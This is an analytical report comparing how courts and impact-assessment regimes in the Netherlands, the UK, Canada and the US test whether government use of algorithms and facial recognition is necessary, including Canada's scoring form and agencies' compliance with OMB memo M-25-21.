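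In the force's statistics, white northern Europeans accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones, and the officer who compiled the figures saw no sign of bias. But the figures cover only people who triggered an alert, and nobody knew the make-up of the crowd. If 0.5% of the people walking past were from other groups, the software wrongly flagged them about three times as often as white northern Europeans, but if 5% were, it wrongly flagged them less than a third as often. The judges also rejected the idea that a trial deserves more leeway, and thought that, if anything, a trial makes it more important to gather this information.

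The remaining ground, about a data protection policy document, failed largely because both deployments came before the law that required one.

Bridges won a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, and both sides agreed that no other remedy was necessary. The force could therefore correct the breaches by tightening its policies, redoing its data protection impact assessment and checking the software for bias, without having to show that it needed facial recognition.

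### What happened next

The SyRI ruling is final because the Dutch government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. Privacy First overstates the ruling when it describes it as an order to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis, since the judges accepted risk profiling in principle.

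Police use of facial recognition has grown in Britain. The Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). The force plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Liberty's director told Foot (*Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, 2026) that the force should pause its use of the technology until there is a law.

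The Home Office opened a consultation on such a law in December 2025, more than five years after Bridges. It announced its plans on November 4, 2026, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*. Police use would have to be "intelligence led and proportionate", forces would have to follow a statutory code, and the technology would have to undergo independent testing for bias. In extreme cases, an independent watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

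These plans respond to the grounds on which Bridges won, but nothing in the announcement requires police to show that each deployment is necessary. The closest rule lets them use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". The Court of Appeal had suggested that police should have reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist *will* be present. In central London, wanted people could be present on any day of the year. The rule also doesn't require police to compare facial recognition with other methods, and the officers who want the cameras would apply it themselves. The bill may be stricter than the press release.

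It's also unclear what "wanted" would cover. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. Most of the 86 were evidently not wanted for anything.

Data protection law already allows police to process facial measurements only where "strictly necessary" for law enforcement. In Bridges, the lower court found that South Wales Police met this standard, for the same reasons that it found the use proportionate. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, disagreed on appeal, but the judges ruled that this was outside the grounds of appeal. The regulator argued in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that data protection law must remain central. If it does, the strict necessity standard will survive,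 but a police force will still be able to apply it without outside approval.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would be and who would judge whether each application works. He published these questions on November 17 in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), when the government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. The Home Office is also considering live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). This aim differs from catching violent criminals, so a proper necessity test would have to start again.

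### Judges and assessors

Judges can tell a public body that it has misread the law. The Dutch legislature had checked the SyRI bill against the right to private life and found no breach, and South Wales Police had reached the same conclusion about its cameras. Officials writing an assessment are unlikely to find their own employer's policies unlawful. A court can also hold secrecy against a public body, as the Dutch court did with the state, and it can strip a statute of legal force, which no DPIA can do.

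But a court has to wait for a claimant. The Hague court turned away two authors who had sued as individuals, because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data, and the law did not require anyone to tell them whether it had. South Wales Police could not check whether its cameras had scanned Bridges, and the case went ahead only because the force accepted his account. Judges also rule only on the points that the parties raise, and their rulings come late. The SyRI law had been in force for six years when the court struck it down, and the Welsh cameras had been running for more than three.

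An assessor can start before anyone's data are at stake and can ask about alternatives whether or not a lawyer raises them. Assessors are also better placed than courts to settle technical questions. The Court of Appeal heard conflicting evidence about bias from a computer scientist and the manufacturer, and said it was not its role to decide between them. Data from the street could not settle the matter, because the software deleted the measurements that would have shown who had walked past. A laboratory test avoids that problem by using faces whose race and sex the testers already know. The Home Office reports that the software in its government-funded vans has been independently tested.

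An assessor could also find out how many of the 173 people arrested in Croydon the police would have caught anyway. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but the Home Office's announcement does not compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras. Running the cameras in some areas and putting extra officers in others would give a better answer and also test a less intrusive alternative.

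## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, before the Hague court's 2020 ruling on SyRI. It requires a federal department to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), a structured record of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards, before using an automated decision system. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees government administration, issued the directive. Its civil service staff, the Treasury Board Secretariat, maintain the AIA form.

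The directive binds departments, but it is government policy rather than a statute, so Parliament never voted on it. It will probably remain the main federal rule on the government's own use of AI, because the government chose targeted measures over a single AI law in its June 2026 national AI strategy, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

### Which systems need an assessment

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the number of institutions covered at about 97. A system needs an AIA if a department built or bought it after April 1, 2020, or has significantly changed it since, and uses it to make or support decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Systems without AI, such as hand-written rules, also count if they replace or assist an official's judgment, but software that applies a fixed legal rule, such as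 a minimum age, doesn't. Pilots count as soon as their output contributes to decisions about real people.

The directive applies even if the system only supplies a score or a summary and an official makes the decision. If the invented benefits office were a federal department, its model for choosing which claims to check would need an AIA. The Canada Revenue Agency would not need one for a similar model, because the agency's own statute exempts it. The directive also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces and national security systems, although the Secretariat wants departments running those systems to comply as far as security allows.

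A department that can't meet a requirement may apply for an exception. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the project and the department's chief information officer must approve the request before it goes to a government-wide technology review board.

### How the scoring works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide to the form, gives these figures as of May 2026:

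| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Risk, total** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation, total** | **41** | **77** |

The department adds up the system's risk points, and good mitigation answers can reduce this score. It then divides the score by 169, and the resulting percentage determines the system's level, from I to IV.

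The impact questions, which cover people's rights, health and finances and whether the department can undo a mistake, are worth fewer points in total than the questions about data. A system with the maximum impact score and no other points would get 31%, which is Level II. Adding all eight points for the type of decision would raise it only to 36%. Systems that make serious decisions nearly always use personal information, which adds points, so real systems would score higher. Still, the directive describes Level IV as the level for very high and irreversible impacts, and those impacts alone can't put a system there.

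Departments that don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score, so on risk questions ignorance makes a system look safer. Suppose a system should score 90, which is 53% and Level III, but the department can't answer questions worth six points. It records 84, which is just under 50%, and the system is rated Level II. Under a necessity test, missing evidence would count against the agency instead. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the form's wording as of spring 2025, which includes an "unsure" option for a few questions, such as whether the training data represent the people the system will serve. A department that selects it has to explain why.

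### What each level requires

These are the main requirements in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
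| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

At Level III, a department approves its own system, because approval comes from the deputy head, the senior civil servant who runs the department. Outside approval, from the Treasury Board, is required only at Level IV. The directive gives neither the deputy head nor the Treasury Board a test to apply, and it does not require them to refuse a system that the department doesn't need.

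The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, added approval at Levels I and II by the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme. This makes an identifiable official responsible for the decision, but that official has an interest in approving the system because it is for their own programme.

Expert review is a better check on quality. The reviewers may be academics, government scientists, non-profit researchers or paid contractors, and the department must publish the review or a summary before launch. Under the 2023 text, they review the system. The 2024 draft also asked them to review the AIA and its supporting documents, so someone independent would at least see the department's stated reasons.

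### From Level III to Level II

Suppose the invented benefits office is a federal department and its model scores 90 risk points out of 169. That is 53%, or Level III. The office then answers the mitigation questions and earns 62 of the 77 points. The rule for the final score is:

$$\text{final score} = \begin{cases} 0.85 \times \text{risk score} & \text{if mitigation is at least 80\% of its maximum} \\ \text{risk score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

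Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so 62 points are just enough. The score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the model at Level II. With 61 points, it would have stayed at Level III.

That one point changes what the office must do. At Level III, the deputy head must approve the model and a person must make the final decision on every claim. At Level II, under the 2023 text, the office needs no senior approval and the model may stop payments without human review. The office would still need an expert review and a public notice, and would have to explain its decision to anyone who lost a benefit. It could also get its 62 points without any for consultation, because the other mitigation questions are worth up to 67.

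The reduction for good mitigation answers moves systems with risk scores between roughly 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II. It also raises the threshold for Level IV from about 129 points to about 150, so a department that qualifies for it will rarely need Treasury Board approval.

A department's mitigation answers count when the form calculates the project's impact level. That level then determines which measures the department has to take, and taking them doesn't lower the level by itself. So there is no conflict, despite appearances, with the Secretariat's guide, which tells departments that carrying out the required measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project".

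But the official statement is true of any one form, not of a project over its lifetime. A new AIA can change the level, and departments must complete the form twice, first at the start of design and again before launch. The mitigation questions also overlap with the directive's requirements, such as giving people ways to challenge a decision. So the office could come out at Level III during design, do some of what the directive requires of everyone, and come out at Level II on the second form.

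The reduction is defensible because good safeguards lower risk, and departments have more reason to plan them early if they get credit for them. But the lower level removes other safeguards, including approval by a deputy head, who might refuse. Better data and privacy protection don't replace that approval. Losing the human decision-maker may matter less if Green is right that human oversight of algorithms mostly fails.

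### How need got onto the form

For its first four years, the directive did not require departments to justify using automation. The form had a question about business motives, such as cutting transaction costs, but a department did not have to show that automation was necessary. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies pointed this out in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. They worked on the Secretariat's AI policy team and were giving the team's view rather than the government's.

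Bitar and colleagues worried that departments were adopting AI because it was popular, and wrote that adoption had not always come with "a clear and demonstrable need". The government's IT agency had found that around 80% of federal institutions were exploring AI in 2019–20, with more than 300 projects under way.

Bitar and colleagues considered a stricter model, the principles that Canada's privacy commissioner published for contact-tracing apps during the pandemic. These required an app to be necessary for a specific purpose, tailored to it and likely to work. The researchers thought the principles might help departments justify automation more generally, but advised against a separate requirement because it would be "difficult to define and consistently apply general criteria". They proposed adding questions to the AIA instead. Departments would have to think about their reasons for automating,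 the public could read the answers, and a court reviewing a decision might find them useful.

The difficulty is real if the criteria must include a pass mark, but a rule can work without one, as the courts' general test does. Federal policy already has a general standard of this kind for data. According to the Secretariat's guide to the form, the personal information that an automation project collects must be "demonstrably necessary for the program or activity". Departments therefore have to meet a necessity standard for the data they put into a system, but not for the system itself.

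The government took the advice, and its chief information officer announced the changes in April 2023 in *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the same review also led the government to extend the directive to its internal services and to require departments to publish the AIA and the findings of the expert review before launch.

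### What departments now have to answer

The spring 2025 wording has twelve questions under the heading "Reasons for automation". Two of them come close to a necessity test:

- "Have alternative non-automated processes been considered?" The department ticks yes or no. If it ticks yes, it must explain why it preferred automation.
- "What would be the consequence of not deploying the system?" The department can choose among several answers: it could not deliver the service at all, or not in a timely or efficient manner; costs would be too high; quality would be lower; or it would miss its performance targets. It can also tick "other" and describe the consequence.

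A department that answers "no" on alternatives does not have to explain further. The second question has no option for "not much would happen", so a department that believes this must write it in under "other". The question about how well the system will meet people's needs offers "slightly", "moderately" and "very effective", but not "ineffective". The listed motives for automating include the use of "innovative approaches", an aim that an alternative such as a simpler application form could not meet.

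Three less prominent questions may do more good. Departments must state their current performance targets, how well they are meeting them, and how they expect the system to change their performance. The hypothetical office would have to report its caseworkers' 200 errors and its forecast of 240 with the system. The directive also requires departments to publish information on a system's effectiveness once it is running, so outsiders could check the forecast if the department gave real numbers.

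It isn't clear whether the two questions on need affect the score. The 2025 wording doesn't list points for individual questions, and the scoring table in the Secretariat's guide gives only totals for each part. The reasons for automation belong to the project part, which has ten scored questions worth up to 22 points. The 2025 wording has more than ten tick-box questions in that part, so some probably carry no points, but neither document identifies them.

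Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment would not work as a necessity test even if a weak answer on need added risk points. The 22 project points make up 13% of the total, about half the width of an impact level. Extra points could only move the system to a higher level, and the department would then have to add safeguards to a system it still didn't need. No answer leads to a refusal, so a department could report that it had considered no alternatives and that caseworkers could manage without the model, publish those answers in both official languages, and still deploy it.

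### Counting the assessments

Departments had published five AIAs by the time of the third review. To explain the low number, Bitar and colleagues noted that the directive covered only systems from April 2020 onward, that the pandemic had taken up a lot of staff time, and that some departments may not have heard of the directive. By August 2024 the total had reached 22, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. Nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department. Others covered a police tool for sorting images of child sexual abuse and a model for screening air cargo. That count is more than two years old, so the total is probably higher now.

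In November 2025 the government published a register of the AI systems in its departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports over 400 systems at 42 institutions. The register has 409 entries and leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers.

Dividing 22 by 409 gives about 5%, but this is not a reliable compliance rate. The two counts are 15 months apart, and the register includes systems that departments are only exploring or have retired. Some federal AI dates back to 1994, long before the directive, and many of the systems have nothing to do with decisions about individuals. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% were for internal use, to make the government more efficient. However, a tool that only staff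 see can still influence a decision about a member of the public.

The register could answer the question if each entry showed whether the directive applied and linked to the AIA, but entries do neither. The legal scholar Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggested such links during a public consultation that ran until March 2026, and observed that only some of the AIAs that should be public are. An entry has fields for a system's developer, vendor, status, data sources and expected results, among others, but none for why the department chose AI or what else it considered. Das and colleagues mainly criticize the register for leaving out the staff discretion, training and uncertainty involved in running these systems. As a result, the systems look like reliable tools, even though some are used to make decisions that people might want to contest.

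### Late assessments and a hiring campaign

Some departments published their AIAs only after their systems were running. This didn't clearly break a rule, since the directive originally required publication without saying when, and the Secretariat had only encouraged departments to publish first. The 2023 amendments required departments to publish before their systems began running.

The amendments also closed a gap that journalists had exposed. The Department of National Defence had used automated tools in a campaign to recruit a more diverse group of executives. The tools shortlisted candidates from behavioural assessments and matched them with vacancies. A biased or inaccurate tool could have defeated the purpose of the campaign, but the directive covered only services to people outside government, so it did not apply to hiring. Bitar and colleagues listed the press reports among the reasons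 to widen the scope. A department that wants to use a similar tool now has to complete an AIA. It would have to state whether it had considered other ways to recruit executives, but it would be allowed to answer no.

Departments that ignore the directive can face consequences under the government's general framework for enforcing its policies, ranging from training to financial penalties for officials and limits on a department's powers. At the time of the third review, the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action under the directive. The 2024 consultation draft had no section on consequences, although the general framework could presumably still apply.

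The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation presentation, proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary of these reports. Under the draft text, the official would have to approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent, and send it to the Secretariat before launch. This proposal probably survived, because the Secretariat's 2026 guide refers to a second reporting requirement with the same number as the one in the draft. It is the closest the directive comes to making a department prove something to anyone else before launch, but the official has to vouch that the system is fair and fit for purpose, not that it is needed. Existing systems had until June 24, 2026 to comply with the directive, according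 to *SCITUS*, so it is too early to judge whether the signatures have changed anything.

The fourth review also proposed listing unacceptable uses in a separate directive. The list included emotion recognition, scoring people on their social behaviour, and predicting crime from AI profiling alone. It also included live facial recognition in public places, except where the benefit outweighs the risk of harm. The presentation's example of an unacceptable use was searching a crowd for people who owe a regulatory fine. This would be a ban with exceptions, so a department could be refused. But the exception as worded involves only the last step of the proportionality test, weighing benefit against harm, so a police force could meet it without comparing the cameras with anything less intrusive.

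### Has an assessment ever stopped a project?

Neither review mentions a department that dropped or changed a project because of an AIA, and neither do Kaye's interviews with Hall and Deshaies. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because departments publish only the final AIA, which they complete before launch. If a department fills in the form at the design stage, sees what Level III would involve and gives up, the public sees nothing. The form may work best in these cases, but nobody outside government can count them. Publishing the abandoned AIAs, perhaps after a delay, would take very little effort.

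Deshaies told Kaye that the forms have improved. IT departments used to write many of them alone, but lawyers and programme specialists now help with the better ones. Departments can ask the Secretariat's team for help but don't have to.

The AIA has so far most clearly benefited people outside government. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, had tried with little success to get the immigration department's analyses of how its systems affect different groups. The department published one such analysis alongside the AIA for a tool that helps process work permits for young people. It showed that an applicant's travel history, country of origin and medical requests affected how the tool sorted them. A lawyer can use that information in a client's case, even if it doesn't lead the department to reconsider the tool.

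Applicants get much less out of the AIA. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the AIA for the immigration department's visitor visa system, which sorts applications by risk, with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The department had met the directive's requirements by publishing the AIA and an expert review by the National Research Council, but applicants were still piecing together how decisions worked from one another's experiences. Many of the public complaints about automation in immigration concern a different tool, Chinook, which condenses files so that officers can decide faster. The department replies that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool, not AI. The directive covers any summary that an officer uses in a decision, whatever software produced it, but Chinook could be exempt because the department has used it since 2018.

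Das and colleagues also found that the AIA did not adequately capture the harm of waiting. Applicants put jobs, studies and family visits on hold for months without knowing why. If the delays are that bad, a tool that shortens them is worth more than the AIA reflects. But to establish need, the department would have to show that the tool does shorten them, including for the people it sorts to the back of the queue, and that hiring more officers wouldn't.

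## The United States: minimum practices for high-impact AI

The US federal rules are stricter on paper than Canada's, where no answer on the form stops a project. A US agency must stop using a high-impact AI system that lacks the required safeguards. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued the first version of the rules in March 2024 under President Biden, as M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. On April 3, 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced that memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. A companion memo, M-25-22, covers purchasing.

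Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as the year before, and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Each agency decides which of its uses are high-impact.

### Alternatives in the 2024 memo

Under M-24-10, an agency had to complete an impact assessment before using AI that affected people's rights or safety. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, with measures the agency could check after launch, such as lower costs or shorter waits. If the agency couldn't quantify the benefit, OMB expected a written analysis showing that AI was "better suited to accomplish the relevant task as compared to alternative strategies".

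This is about as close as OMB has come to a necessity test, but the comparison appears only in the sentence about benefits an agency can't measure. An agency with figures could argue that it didn't have to make the comparison. The invented benefits office has figures, 240 errors against 200, so it could have left the simpler application form out of its assessment. Without figures, it would have had to explain why the model was better than the form. This is backwards, because measuring one option doesn't show whether another would do better.

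"Better suited" is also a different standard from necessity. The option that does a task best is still unnecessary if a less harmful option would do it well enough. For example, face recognition might be unnecessary for finding a suspect even if it is better suited to the task than extra officers are.

M-24-10 was stronger on balancing, the last step of the proportionality test. OMB said agencies should weigh the expected benefits against the risks, and should not use the AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" them. Test results should also show that the system would deliver its benefits in real conditions. The word "should" left agencies some discretion, but OMB required a reviewer who had not worked on the system to check that the benefits outweighed the risks.

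### The comparison in the 2025 memo

Under M-25-21, the agency has to assess the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". This duty to compare is in one respect wider than before, because it covers every high-impact system, whether or not the agency has figures. But the agency has to compare AI only with what it does now, so the comparison is easier to pass when the current process is worse. The benefits office has never tried the simpler form, so the form isn't an existing process, and the model passes without being compared with it.

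OMB also dropped the instruction not to use AI whose benefits don't outweigh its risks. The assessment must still cover costs, savings and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, including the effects of not using AI. An agency must stop using AI whose risks it can't properly mitigate, and must have a plan to suspend a high-impact system that performs badly. But the memo sets no threshold for either, and agencies don't have to judge whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A reviewer from the same agency, who did not help develop the system, lists any gaps in the assessment. The official who signs to accept the risk must see those comments but can go ahead anyway. OMB encourages agencies to choose a signatory who is accountable for what the system is meant to achieve. In Canada, too, the official who signs is responsible for the programme that would use the system.

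The assessment is one of seven minimum practices. The others are:

- testing before deployment, under conditions that reflect expected real-world results
- monitoring for harm and declining performance after launch
- training for the staff who operate the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- human review and a chance to appeal for people whom a decision affects
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

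If a vendor keeps its code secret, the agency must still test the system from outside, for instance by querying it and studying the results. South Wales Police, which could not get details of its software's training data, had no such instruction.

M-24-10 had also required agencies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, such as a refused benefit. The list in M-25-21 omits this duty. That weakens the right to appeal, because people who don't know that a system scored them have less reason to question the result. The Hague court encountered the same problem in the SyRI case.

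These practices are binding conditions, and missing evidence counts against the agency. If a high-impact system doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. But the agency judges its own compliance. OMB can demand documents, yet M-25-21 gives it no power to approve a system in advance and contains no penalties. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system would have to sue under another law.

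### What counts as high-impact

Under M-25-21, a system is high-impact if an agency relies on its output as "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects areas such as civil rights, access to jobs and services, or health and safety. The word "a" means that a decision can have several principal bases. OMB adds that a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. However, a footnote says that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the result.

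M-25-21 lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including face matching by law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals, fraud detection in government services, and federal hiring. The benefits office's model would be on this list, but the list's heading limits it to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. The presumption therefore doesn't settle whether an AI system serves as a principal basis, which is the question agencies most often dispute.

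The minimum practices don't apply to the intelligence agencies or to national security systems. The Defense Department has to follow them in its other work but doesn't have to publish a list of its AI uses, so outsiders can't check whether it complies. The memo also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which the Canadian directive can cover. The Dutch state described SyRI as a simple decision tree, and if officials wrote that tree by hand, the American rules would not have applied to it.

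### Waivers, pilots and reclassification

An agency can keep a system running without the full set of practices if it obtains a waiver, calls the system a pilot, or decides that the system isn't high-impact.

Waivers are the hardest to get. The agency's chief AI officer must determine in writing that following a practice would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that it is still justified.

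Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but OMB sets no maximum size or length. People should be able to opt in or out where possible, and agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. The earlier memo, M-24-10, had no general exemption for pilots. It excused agencies only when they were evaluating a product before buying it or testing one to comply with the memo.

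Reclassifying a system removes every requirement, and it has become easier. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a system on the presumed list did not belong there, and the officer needed a risk assessment of that particular system. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can decide this and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The officer can reverse the decision. The agency must publish a summary of each decision and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

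An official who wants to avoid the minimum practices has a reason to prefer reclassifying a system over seeking a waiver, because reclassification takes less effort and removes more requirements. M-24-10 let agencies ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, but M-25-21 doesn't. Without an extension, an agency that needed three more months to finish testing had to shut the system down, reclassify it or justify a waiver.

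### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, then asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table gives the main results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it reported | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them | Reasons for withdrawing the four |
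| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every non-compliant use; listed one high-impact use | Names of the uses it stopped |
| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses; listed one high-impact use | An independent review of that use |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot and kept two other uses | Information about appeals for the two |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not needed to end anything | Risk levels for its uses |
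| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system | Some of the practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot | A reply to FedScoop |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Nothing | A public update |

Veterans Affairs reports the best record. Its systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and cancers could be missed if the department used an untested model or switched off a good one. But the department wrote its own answers, and a completed field doesn't prove that a test was adequate.

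Labor's answer is the clearest statement from any agency that the deadline stopped a use of AI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that any use that fell short "has been paused or discontinued". But the department didn't name any, and its earlier inventory had no risk levels, so outsiders can't identify them by comparing it with the current one. Labor's one remaining high-impact use is a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA's spokesperson said that its high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but NASA's inventory listed the independent review as unfinished.

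Some of the reclassifications look justified. The Department of Energy had listed two Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, but a general office assistant is unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. The same may be true of the Environmental Protection Agency's records system. If staff were over-cautious in the first inventory, correcting it does not harm the public.

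Energy also had one of the few waivers that FedScoop found. It excused a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned from independent review. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need a waiver. Both laboratories are run by contractors, and the memo's definition of an agency leaves out government-owned facilities run by contractors, so the rules may not have applied to them.

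FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that parts of the Justice Department had not completed the required assessments before the deadline and described the work as in progress.

### Homeland Security before the deadline

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs many of the systems that most need scrutiny, including those of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). In January 2026 it listed 51 AI uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 fell into categories presumed to be high-impact, but officials had decided they weren't, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

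For most of the 46, DHS reasoned that the AI only supports a decision. One of them, ELITE, is a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS argued that its output is "limited to normalized address data". Although an address isn't a decision to arrest anyone, officers may need one to make an arrest, and the inventory doesn't show how often they would have gone to the same address without the tool.

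The practice predates M-25-21. Just Security, a law and policy website, criticised DHS for deciding under the 2024 memo that a translation tool for immigration agents did not affect rights. Agents would probably use such a tool to explain to people their rights and deadlines. By July 2026, ICE's inventory listed a real-time translation service, apparently the same project, as high-impact.

DHS had reasons for falling behind. By April, a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days, after a 43-day shutdown the previous year. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, told FedScoop that this was no excuse, because the department had a year's notice. M-25-21 also requires an agency that hasn't finished its paperwork to stop using the system until it has, so missing staff explain why an assessment was late but not why the system kept running.

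DHS published its update in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. The update filled in most of the missing risk sections, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It also changed the status of several systems, including three of the four below.

### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field. An agent photographs someone's face, and CBP's matching systems compare it with government records. If there is no match, the agent can capture fingerprints with the phone's camera. People can't decline, according to a DHS privacy document quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Agents can photograph citizens too, and DHS keeps the images for 15 years, even when they match nobody.

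ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025, seven weeks after OMB issued M-25-21. In January 2026, DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* classed the app as high-impact and listed every risk practice as "in-progress", including testing before deployment. ICE had therefore used the app for eight months without finishing the tests that were supposed to come first. The inventory entry claims greater speed and efficiency but gives no figures. It also states that ICE did not test or evaluate the matching models, because CBP runs them.

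The memo is unclear about whether this broke the rules at the time. OMB requires an impact assessment "before deploying" a high-impact system but also gives agencies 365 days to document their compliance. ICE could read the year as a grace period that also covers new systems. That reading defeats the purpose of a test before use, because an agency could launch any system during the year and assess it afterwards. ICE could no longer rely on that reading after April 3, 2026, when the year ended.

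Privacy rules didn't stop ICE from using the app either. DHS policy expects a full privacy impact assessment for mobile apps that collect biometric data, but ICE relied on a shorter screening document, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*.

FedScoop still described the app as in use after the April deadline, and it was not among the systems that DHS retired by July. DHS did not publicly explain how, or whether, it had completed the assessment on time. In June, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) described a DHS document with plans to give local police the facial recognition technology that immigration agents use. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that the plan could reach more than a thousand police agencies. Local police would be new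 users in a new setting, so evidence about trained federal agents would not show that the technology was fit for purpose there.

### The Hurricane Score

ICE had used the Hurricane Score since February 2019. It rated people with pending immigration cases whom ICE was monitoring in the community instead of detaining, on a scale from one to five. A higher score meant a higher estimated chance that the person would abscond. The score is predictive optimization as Wang and colleagues use the term, and DHS classed it as high-impact.

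ICE had retired the score by July 2026. This is the most significant withdrawal in any of the inventories, because the score affected people in a weak legal position and had been in use for seven years. ICE did not explain why it stopped. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, speculated to FedScoop that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended. ICE may also have decided that the required testing wasn't worth doing, found that the score failed a test, or replaced it with something else. The OMB rules would have contributed to the retirement under only some of these explanations.

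### The license plate tool and the CBP identity tool

ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis tool searches for patterns in vehicle movements that investigators might miss. It went into operation in September 2025. In early 2026, DHS was still assessing it and had not developed a fail-safe, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In July, ICE moved the tool back to pilot status and deleted the risk fields, all of which had been marked "in-progress".

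Pilots are exempt from the practices, so the change let ICE keep using the tool without completing them. The change would be legitimate if ICE had reduced the tool to a small trial with an end date and the chief AI officer had certified it. ICE gave no reason for the change, and the inventory doesn't show whether it made that reduction. It is also hard to see how drivers could opt out of having their license plates read.

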